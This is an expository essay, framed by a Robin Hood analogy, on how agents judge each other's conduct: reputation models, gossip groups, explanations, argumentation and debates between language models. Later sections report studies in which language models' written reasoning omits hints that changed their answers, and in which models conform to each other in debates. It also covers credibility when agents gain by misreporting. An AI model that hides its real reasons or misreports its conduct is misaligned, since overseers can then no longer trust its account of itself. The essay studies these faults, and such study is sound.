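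A graded score might cope with noise better than a label of "good" or "bad". If a judge misreads one of a trader's ten good trades, the trader's ethical image falls from 1.0 to 0.9 and the trader is still congruent. In the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, one misread act can change an agent's label from good to bad. As its title suggests, *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* supports the use of finer grades. But *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* finds that if reputations respond only weakly to what agents do, cooperation needs a larger benefit relative to its cost to remain stable. A reputation that changes slowly protects an agent from one misunderstanding, but it also protects an agent for a while after it stops helping anyone.

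### Seeing the recipient as the donor did

Little John refused to help Tuck, whom he considered bad, and such a refusal counts as good under stern judging. The quarrel in the band would have ended at once if Robin Hood had asked what Little John thought of Tuck.

Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019), in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*, added this kind of judgement to the model. An egocentric observer uses its own opinion of the recipient, as in a blind judgement. An empathetic observer uses the donor's opinion, which makes the judgement partially informed. The number E is the probability that an observer does the latter, so E = 0 means never and E = 1 means always. ("Empathy" here doesn't involve any feeling for the donor.)

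Their equations show how much this matters. Take a large population in which everyone helps those they think are good and refuses everyone else. Help fails by accident 2% of the time, and observers record the wrong verdict 2% of the time. The proportion of opinions that are favourable then settles at these values:

| Rule | Observers use their own view (E = 0) | Observers use the donor's view (E = 1) |
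|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 50% | 96% |
| Simple standing | 83% | 96% |
| Scoring | 34% | 34% |
| Shunning | 2% | 34% |

The 50% for stern judging is no better than tossing a coin. Once half of all opinions are favourable, a donor and an observer agree about the recipient half the time. The observer approves of the donor when they agree and disapproves when they don't, so half of the new opinions are favourable too. If everyone starts with a good reputation and every observer rejudges everyone each round, the population reaches this state in six rounds, with favourable opinions falling to 96%, 89%, 78%, 64%, 54% and then 50%.

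If observers use the donor's view, mistakes don't build up in this way, because a donor who acts properly on a mistaken opinion keeps a good reputation. Radzvilavicius and colleagues point out that this case (E = 1) is mathematically equivalent to the older models in which everyone agrees. The observers don't have to settle who is right about Tuck, as long as they judge Little John by his own opinion of Tuck.

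In simulations with 100 agents that could change their strategies, average cooperation ranged from almost none to almost complete, depending on E. Stern judging produced the most cooperation when empathy was high. Scoring produced the most when there was no empathy, because it ignores the recipient's standing, so observers can disagree only about the act itself. Scoring did better without empathy than the table suggests, probably because some agents helped everyone, which scoring always rewards.

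### Whether perspective-taking lasts

Even if empathy is good for a population, it may not benefit the individual. An agent that judges others more favourably also helps more of them, and loses an amount c each time. The agent benefits only if others think better of it as a result.

Radzvilavicius and colleagues worked out when empathy spreads among agents that copy whoever earns more. For stern judging, with the 2% error rates above and a benefit five times the cost, their formula gives two critical values of E, about 0.27 and 0.73. A population that starts above 0.27 moves towards 0.73 and keeps cooperating, while one that starts below 0.27 loses its empathy, and then its agents stop helping each other. Shunning also has a threshold, but populations above it move all the way to E = 1.

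Simple standing can't sustain empathy over the long term. If everyone helps only those they think are good, empathy moves to a stable level, but agents that help everyone can then spread. As they do, the level of empathy that is advantageous falls, and as empathy falls, they become even more common. Empathy eventually reaches zero, and agents that never help can then take over.

Perspective-taking restores cooperation in this model under favourable conditions. Everyone uses the same moral rule, so an observer who adopts the donor's opinion of a recipient is never adopting a different moral standard. The observer also knows the donor's opinion without having to infer it, and the donor cannot lie.

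Suppose Prince John breaks these conditions by treating everyone as bad. If observers use stern judging and accept his opinion of each recipient, they must approve every time he refuses to help, so he keeps a perfect reputation without ever helping anyone. Radzvilavicius and colleagues suspect that fully empathetic populations might encourage such "selfish norms", but they leave the question for future work.

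Robin Hood could protect himself by accepting only Prince John's account of what a peasant did, then applying his own rule to decide whether that made the peasant bad. Little John would still have his excuse, because he honestly misread what Tuck did, but Prince John would have to name something the peasant had done wrong. This takes more information than the model's observers use, and Prince John could still lie about what he saw.

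### Groups with different rules

So far, every judge in a population has used the same rule. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin, 2022) lets the rules differ too. It divides a population into "gossip groups", whose members share all their opinions. Each group judges independently and may have its own rule.

If agents can move to a group whose members earn more, one group usually takes over. To find out which, imagine two groups of equal size whose members all help those their own group considers good. Let g₁₂ be the proportion of group 1's members that group 2 considers good, and define the other proportions in the same way. Group 1 grows if:

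(b − c)(g₁₁ − g₂₂) + (b + c)(g₁₂ − g₂₁) > 0

The left-hand term compares how well the groups treat their own members, and the right-hand term compares how they treat each other. The right-hand term has a larger multiplier because unreturned help leaves the recipient ahead by b and the donor behind by c. If the total is positive, group 1 can take over even if it starts somewhat smaller.

For example, suppose b = 5 and c = 1. The Merry Men consider 90% of their own members good, and the Soldiers consider 80% of theirs good. The Merry Men also consider 70% of the Soldiers good, but the Soldiers consider only 50% of the Merry Men good. The total is 4 × 0.1 + 6 × (−0.2) = −0.8, so the Soldiers grow. The Merry Men help each other more than the Soldiers do, but they lose because they help the Soldiers more often than the Soldiers help them.

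The formula does not depend on whether either group's opinions are correct. A rule can spread because its followers gain by thinking badly of outsiders. Kessinger and colleagues found that stern judging was the strongest competitor among the four rules, and stronger still when agents preferred to deal with their own group. If the whole population converged on stern judging, the model would show only that its followers had earned more, not that it was the best morality.

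Members of a gossip group always agree with each other, which is why stern judging does well here but badly in the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues. This agreement helps less as the population divides into more groups, even if they all use the same rule and nobody can change groups. With the same 2% error rates, the model's rules imply that members judge their own group favourably about 97% of the time, but outsiders only about 50%. Across the population, about 73% of opinions are favourable with two equal groups, 62% with four and 55% with ten. Kessinger and colleagues also found that cooperation becomes less stable as the number of groups grows, unless agents deal mostly with their own group.

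Kessinger and colleagues don't combine different rules with empathy, but the table of rules shows how that combination could fail. Suppose Little John uses simple standing and Robin Hood uses stern judging, and Little John helps a man he thinks is bad. Robin Hood will condemn Little John even if he adopts Little John's opinion of the man, because they disagree about whether helping bad people is good. To approve, Robin Hood would have to use Little John's rule as well, and then he would be testing only whether Little John follows his own rule.

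### Societies of language models

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* describes a social norm by the four probabilities of approving when a donor helps a good recipient, refuses a good one, helps a bad one or refuses a bad one. Stern judging is (1, 0, 0, 1). If a language model approved of refusing a bad recipient only 60% of the time, its last number would be 0.6. Researchers can therefore measure a model's norm and calculate what would happen to a population that adopted it.

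The study assumes that everyone in the population follows the same norm, and it uses averages for the norms it takes from language models. An average can hide consistent disagreement between judges. An average of 0.5 might come from judges that each decide at random, or from two kinds of judge that always give opposite verdicts. In the second case, the population could split into lasting factions, as the band did.

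In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, 18 LLM agents spent 30 rounds producing and sharing goods. Twelve belonged to two families of six, and the other six had no family. After each round, every agent morally judged its partners, which affected how close it felt to them and whom it worked with later. No one told the agents to agree, and because each judgement came from a separate call to the model, two agents could judge the same partner differently.

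The agents formed communities centred on the two families. When all agents had similar skills, only 6.9% of proposals for dividing the work went from one family to the other, compared with 34.2% within families. If agents had chosen whom to approach at random, about 24% would have crossed between the families. Agents who identified strongly with their partners stayed with them after poor results, while those with weaker ties tended to leave.

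This looks like the insular groups in the model by Kessinger and colleagues, but the cause may be different. The agents had family ties from the start, so they might have favoured their relatives regardless of how they judged each other's conduct. The main measures cover things like the division of labour and whose proposals others adopted, but not how often two agents judged the same partner differently.

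## Does it help when agents tell each other what they believe and value?

The band's quarrel lasted because nobody asked Little John why he had refused to help Friar Tuck. In their 2017 report, Boissier and colleagues conclude that agents with different goals and ethics must be able to justify their decisions so that others can judge them.

### Facts, values and reasons

After giving Peter money, Little John can tell Robin Hood what he believed (that Peter was poor), what he values (helping the poor), and why he gave the money (because Peter was poor). The reason adds information, because the first two statements could also be true of a man who gave Peter money only out of friendship.

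Factual beliefs are usually the easiest to act on. If Little John says he thought Peter was poor, Robin Hood can take him to see Peter's silver. A list of values is less informative than it seems. The 2017 report cites psychologists, including Milton Rokeach and Shalom Schwartz, who think people everywhere hold much the same small set of values but rank them differently. If so, almost anyone could truthfully say that they value generosity. Robin Hood learns more if Little John says he puts generosity above loyalty to his friends.

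### One word with two meanings

Even a complete and honest explanation can fail. Suppose again that Robin Hood calls only gifts to the poor generous, while Little John calls every gift generous. Both know that Peter is rich. Little John gives him money anyway and then tells Robin Hood everything:

| Little John's statement | What he means | What Robin Hood understands |
|---|---|---|
| "I think generosity is good." | Giving to anyone is good | Giving to the poor is good |
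| "I gave to Peter because it was generous." | I gave because it was a gift | I gave because Peter is poor |
| "I knew Peter was rich." | Peter is rich | Peter is rich |

As Robin Hood understands them, the last two statements contradict each other, so he wrongly concludes that Little John is lying or very confused. If Little John had left out the last statement, Robin Hood would have mistakenly supposed that Little John thought Peter was poor, and forgiven him for an error he never made.

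This is an ontology mismatch, and Little John can't fix it by being more honest. Robin Hood could discover the mismatch by asking about specific cases, such as whether a gift to Prince John would be generous.

Once agents notice that they disagree, they can argue about it. In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) distinguish disputes over what to do from disputes over what a situation counts as. For example, two parties who disagree about whether something counts as blasphemy may therefore disagree about whether to alert the police. Their system can represent both kinds of dispute, but it assumes that all parties share a formal language and agree on which statements contradict each other.

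Other designs also settle the vocabulary first. In *Contextual Integrity for Augmentation-based Privacy Reasoning*, Ogunniye and Kökciyan propose an ontology of privacy, and then a form of dialogue in which agents argue about privacy conflicts. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), two language models, a critic and a defender, argue over whether another model's answer is safe. Before they start, the system picks five aspects of safety relevant to the case and gives them to both models and the final judge. This keeps the debate on topic, but the models could still understand an aspect differently, and a concern outside the five may never come up.

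### Giving an excuse

*Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2018) simulates what happens when agents explain why they broke a rule. Each agent decides whether to answer its owner's phone in one of five places, including a library and a meeting. The caller and the people nearby can then approve or disapprove. The rules sometimes conflict, since people should ignore calls in a meeting but answer urgent calls from family.

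Some agents followed fixed rules and chose at random when the rules conflicted. Others learned from how people reacted. A third type also explained itself by telling people nearby who had called and how urgent the call was, and by telling the caller its location. Observers then made a partially informed judgement by working out what they would have done in that situation and reacting accordingly.

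Ajmeri and colleagues measured how many agents saw the others' acts as following the rules, and the average payoff to everyone affected by a call. They ran the simulation with 250 and with 1,000 agents:

| Agents | Saw acts as following the rules | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fixed rules | 52–53% | 0.53–0.56 |
| Learned from reactions | 61–64% | 1.11–1.22 |
| Also explained the context | 82–83% | 2.14–2.19 |

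Part of the increase in payoff comes from the scoring. If someone answers a phone in the library, a neighbour normally loses 1 point. When agents explain themselves, a neighbour that would also have answered gains 1 point instead, though the library is just as noisy. People probably mind an interruption less when they know the reason, but this is built into the scoring, so the results aren't evidence for it.

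Explanations helped less when agents cared more about their neighbours' payoffs than their own. Even with explanations, only 48.4% saw acts as following the rules, compared with 41.3% without them. These agents ignored calls they should have answered, to avoid disturbing anyone.

In Ajmeri and colleagues' simulation, the agents always revealed their context and never lied about it. The researchers leave lying for later work, including white lies, such as a man saying that his son is in hospital when the son is in drug rehabilitation. The agents also started with the same rules, so their explanations only had to clear up differences in circumstances. In a later simulation, described in *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022), agents used explanations to find alternative rules as well as to decide on sanctions, and explanations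 again helped.

In *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) gave the agents different values. In each society of 200, half cared only about health and half only about freedom. The agents decided whether to wear masks during a simulated pandemic and gave reasons to the agents they met. In one society they shared everything they knew, in another they shared the rules behind their decisions, and in the third they left out private details unless these related to something that they or the observer valued.

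To illustrate the third approach, Tzeng and colleagues describe Bella, who isn't wearing a mask because the office is safe and masks give her eczema. She and Alice both care about health, so she mentions only that the office is safe.

Observers accepted 60% of these tailored explanations, compared with 58% in each of the other societies. The average payoff, on a scale from −3 to 3, was 0.70, compared with 0.59 and 0.62 in the others. The agents also withheld a quarter of their private information, while those in the other societies withheld almost none. Tzeng and colleagues call the difference in acceptance large relative to the variation between runs, but it amounts to two more accepted explanations in every hundred.

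The higher payoff may not come from better understanding either, because agents whose explanations failed learned to give up their own goals and do what others wanted. Every society in the study shared explanations of some sort, so the results don't show how much worse the agents would have done without any. The agents could also already tell what the others valued, whereas strangers would have to find this out.

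Tailoring an explanation to the judge's values can also mislead the judge. Bella's explanation is true, but Alice may conclude from it that Bella would wear a mask if the office became unsafe, when Bella's eczema might still stop her. An agent that knows which reasons will satisfy its judge can give those reasons even when others mattered more to its decision.

### Settling conflicting rules by argument

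Agents that have told each other their rules may still find that the rules conflict. Formal argumentation, the method behind the AJAR judges, can handle this by treating each party's rules as a source of arguments. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, apply it to a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. The home has to decide whether to call the police:

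| Argument | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Don't call the police, because the home will tell us instead |
| B | The law | Call the police, because this is illegal |
| C | Manufacturer | Don't call the police, because we protect our customers' privacy |
| D | Teenager | Smoking for a medical purpose doesn't count as illegal |
| E | The home's observations | This isn't for a medical purpose |

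A and C conflict with B. D attacks the step in B from smoking to illegality, and E attacks D. A set of arguments is acceptable if its members don't attack each other and if, between them, they attack every outside argument that attacks a member. Nothing attacks E, so the home accepts E and rejects D. This leaves two sets, one with B and E, in which the home calls the police, and one with A, C and E, in which it doesn't.

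If the smoking had been for a medical purpose, argument E would no longer apply and D would defeat B. That fact alone would settle the matter, so the home could avoid involving the police without having to choose between the law and the parents.

As it is, the facts don't settle the question, so Liao and colleagues rank the values behind the arguments. From highest to lowest, these are legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers, and health. Comparing the highest value on each side favors B, which promotes legality, so the home calls the police. Comparing the lowest value on each side gives a tie, because health is the lowest on both. If the parents had written the ranking and put autonomy first, comparing the highest values would have stopped the home from calling the police.

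This method shows exactly where the parties disagree. Alcaraz points out that it may also make the decision easier to explain to people. But if the home calls the police, it overrules the parents based on a ranking that somebody else chose, rather than reaching an agreement with them.

The 2023 version by Liao and colleagues has no fixed ranking. It first checks whether the parties' existing arguments settle the matter. If they don't, it combines the parties' rules to make new arguments. If those don't settle it either, it decides which party should have priority in the situation.

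In their example of a smart speaker, combining two parties' rules produces an argument that neither party's rules would have produced alone. The manufacturer says that being registered in Norway counts as doing business there legally, and the law requires anyone doing business there legally to comply with the European data protection regulation. Together, these rules imply that the manufacturer must comply. That conflicts with another of the manufacturer's rules, which is that the speaker should collect data without permission if it detects a serious danger.

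### Debates between language models

Language models can argue in ordinary language, so nobody has to write their rules down first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, gave pairs of models 1,000 posts from the forum "Am I the Asshole?", choosing those that had most divided its readers. In one format, both models gave a verdict and an explanation without seeing each other's. If they disagreed, each read the other's answer and then answered again, for up to four rounds.

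Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 agreed immediately on 66.1% of posts and after discussion on another 24.5%. They never agreed on the remaining 9.4%. Discussion therefore resolved most of their disagreements, but mainly because Claude changed its mind:

| Debate | First model changed its verdict | Second model changed its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% of posts | 28.2% of posts |
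| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.6% | 41.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.1% | 33.3% |

GPT-4.1's verdicts varied at least this often when the same researchers just repeated the question, even though those posts were easier than the ones in the debates. Claude's and Gemini's reasons therefore seem to have had hardly any effect on it.

GPT-4.1 may simply have had better reasons, but it behaved very differently when the models answered in turn. It agreed with Claude immediately in nearly 90% of debates when Claude went first. When GPT-4.1 went first, Claude agreed immediately in only about 40%, less often than when neither could see the other's answer.

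A judge that weighs reasons should usually reach the same conclusion whether it reads them before or after giving its own verdict. When GPT-4.1 answered first and Claude disagreed, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict about 9% of the time (3.1% of posts out of the 33.9% where they disagreed). When GPT-4.1 read Claude's answer first, its initial verdict differed from Claude's on only roughly 10% of posts, so it seems to have adopted Claude's verdict in about 70% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. GPT-4.1 seems to have been influenced more by conformity when it answered second, and by stubbornness when it answered first, than by good arguments.

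Sachdeva and van Nuenen also fitted a statistical model to all the debates. Each time another model had already given a verdict in the same round, GPT-4.1's odds of giving that verdict were 9.2 times higher. Gemini's were 5.2 times higher, and Claude's barely changed.

The models' stated reasons changed along with their verdicts. Another model listed up to five values in each explanation, and the researchers scored each pair of explanations by dividing the number of values they shared by the total number of distinct values in the two. If each explanation names five values and they share three, the score is 3/7 = 0.43. The average score rose by 30–60% when models started out disagreeing and ended up agreeing, but by only 6–17% when they never agreed.

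This could mean that the models persuaded each other. It could also mean that a model switched its verdict for some other reason and then used its opponent's explanation to justify the new one. We can't tell from the scores which happened. In another test, the researchers told the models that reaching agreement was as important as being correct. The models changed their verdicts more often but didn't agree any more often, so some of these changes didn't happen because one model convinced the other.

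Agreement needn't be a compromise. In the classic mathematical models of how opinions spread, people repeatedly average their opinions with other people's, so if Robin Hood scores a trader at 0.8 and the Sheriff scores him at 0.3, their scores always stay between those two numbers. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that some families of language models do move outside the range of their starting opinions. The models may have found a new argument during the discussion, or the discussion may have brought out a leaning they already had.

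In another form of debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, explains that this depends on truth being easier to argue for than falsehood, which isn't always the case, for example when the person doesn't understand the technical concepts involved. If the question is whether Peter is poor, the side that is right can point to his silver, but neither side has that kind of evidence if the question is whether generosity matters more than loyalty.

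### When the judged agent gains by misreporting

Little John wants Robin Hood to think well of him, so he has a motive to claim that he thought Peter was poor even if he knew otherwise. If he would say this whether or not it was true, Robin Hood learns nothing from it.

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed how much a listener can learn from a better-informed speaker with different interests, when lying carries no penalty and the listener can't check what the speaker says. They found that the speaker can credibly convey some information if their interests are close enough. As their interests diverge, the most informative credible message becomes vaguer, until it conveys nothing.

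We can apply their standard example to Robin Hood and Little John. Little John's conduct deserves a score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely, and only he knows the true one. Robin Hood wants to give the score Little John deserves, while Little John wants one that is higher by an amount b. Each man's loss is the square of the difference between the score given and the score he wants.

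Little John can't credibly report his exact score, because if Robin Hood believed him, Little John would add b to it. But he can credibly give a rough report. When b = 0.05, he can say "bad" for scores below 0.13, "fair" for scores between 0.13 and 0.47, and "good" for anything higher. Robin Hood responds with the middle of the reported range, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73.

Suppose the true score is 0.40, so Little John would like 0.45. If he says "fair", he gets 0.30, which is 0.15 too low. If he says "good", he gets 0.73, which is 0.28 too high. He therefore does best by telling the truth.

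In general, Little John can make up to N distinguishable reports, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b < 1. The typical error in this table is the square root of Robin Hood's average squared error:

| How much higher a score Little John wants (b) | Distinguishable reports | Typical error in Robin Hood's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 |
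| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.29 |

With only one possible report, Robin Hood does no better than if Little John had said nothing.

The example assumes that Little John doesn't want Robin Hood to overrate him by much, perhaps because he would then have to guard more gold than he can handle. If he always wanted the highest possible score, none of his reports would be credible. This is a problem for judges that impose severe penalties, because an agent's unverified excuses become less credible when it has more to lose from a bad verdict.

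### Stated values and actual conduct

Agents can also misreport without meaning to. Some participants in Baron and Hershey's experiments said outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings, but outcomes affected their ratings anyway.

The values that language models state also may not predict what they do. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Shen, Clark and Mitra compared the values that models claimed to hold with the actions they chose in described situations, and found that the two often didn't match. The models only selected these actions and didn't carry them out. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that telling models to emphasise empathy in the debates about forum posts made them mention it 20–40% more, but the course of the debates stayed largely the same. A judge that heard a model talk more about empathy might wrongly expect it to argue differently.

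Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

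These models date from early 2025, and later ones may differ, but a judge shouldn't assume that written reasoning is complete. It is more useful when it reveals a bad reason, as when Qwen3-4B wrote that the user might be in a bad mood after reading about an untidy roommate. If it gives only good reasons, others may still have influenced the answer.

### Checking what an agent says

A check makes an agent's statements more informative if it deters or exposes lies. After Little John's first gift to Peter, Robin Hood was 80% confident that Little John shared his values and thought Peter was poor. Little John now tells him so. If Little John would say this whether or not it was true, Robin Hood should stay at 80%. But suppose Little John would always say it if it were true, but the risk of being caught means he would say it only 40% of the time if it were false. Robin Hood's confidence should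 then rise to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 91%.

Past conduct is useful evidence of an agent's values because it is hard to fake. If Little John says he gives to the poor but nearly all his gifts over ten years went to friends, Robin Hood has good reason to doubt him. A long record of small gifts to the poor is less reassuring if the next decision involves a chest of gold, because a dishonest man could afford small gifts to earn trust.

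Third parties can help too. Will Scarlet may have seen Little John admiring Peter's silver a week before the gift. Robin Hood should ask Will what he saw and not just whether he thinks Little John is good, because Will's opinion also depends on Will's ethics. Robin should also ask how Will knows, because Will adds no new evidence if he is only repeating what Little John told him.

A program's beliefs and values are easier to inspect than a person's. If Little John were a program that kept dated records, Robin Hood could look up what it believed about Peter before the gift, when it had no reason to invent an excuse. In *The Jiminy Advisor*, each party can inspect the others' rules. However, inspection reduces privacy, and it works best when a program stores its beliefs and rules as separate statements, which language models don't do.

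Even a complete record might not show which belief led Little John to give Peter money. If Little John were a program, Robin Hood could copy him, change only the copy's belief that Peter was poor, and see whether it still gave Peter money. If it did, that belief wasn't the reason for the gift. Because Little John was a man, Robin Hood had to tell him the truth about Peter and wait for the next gift.
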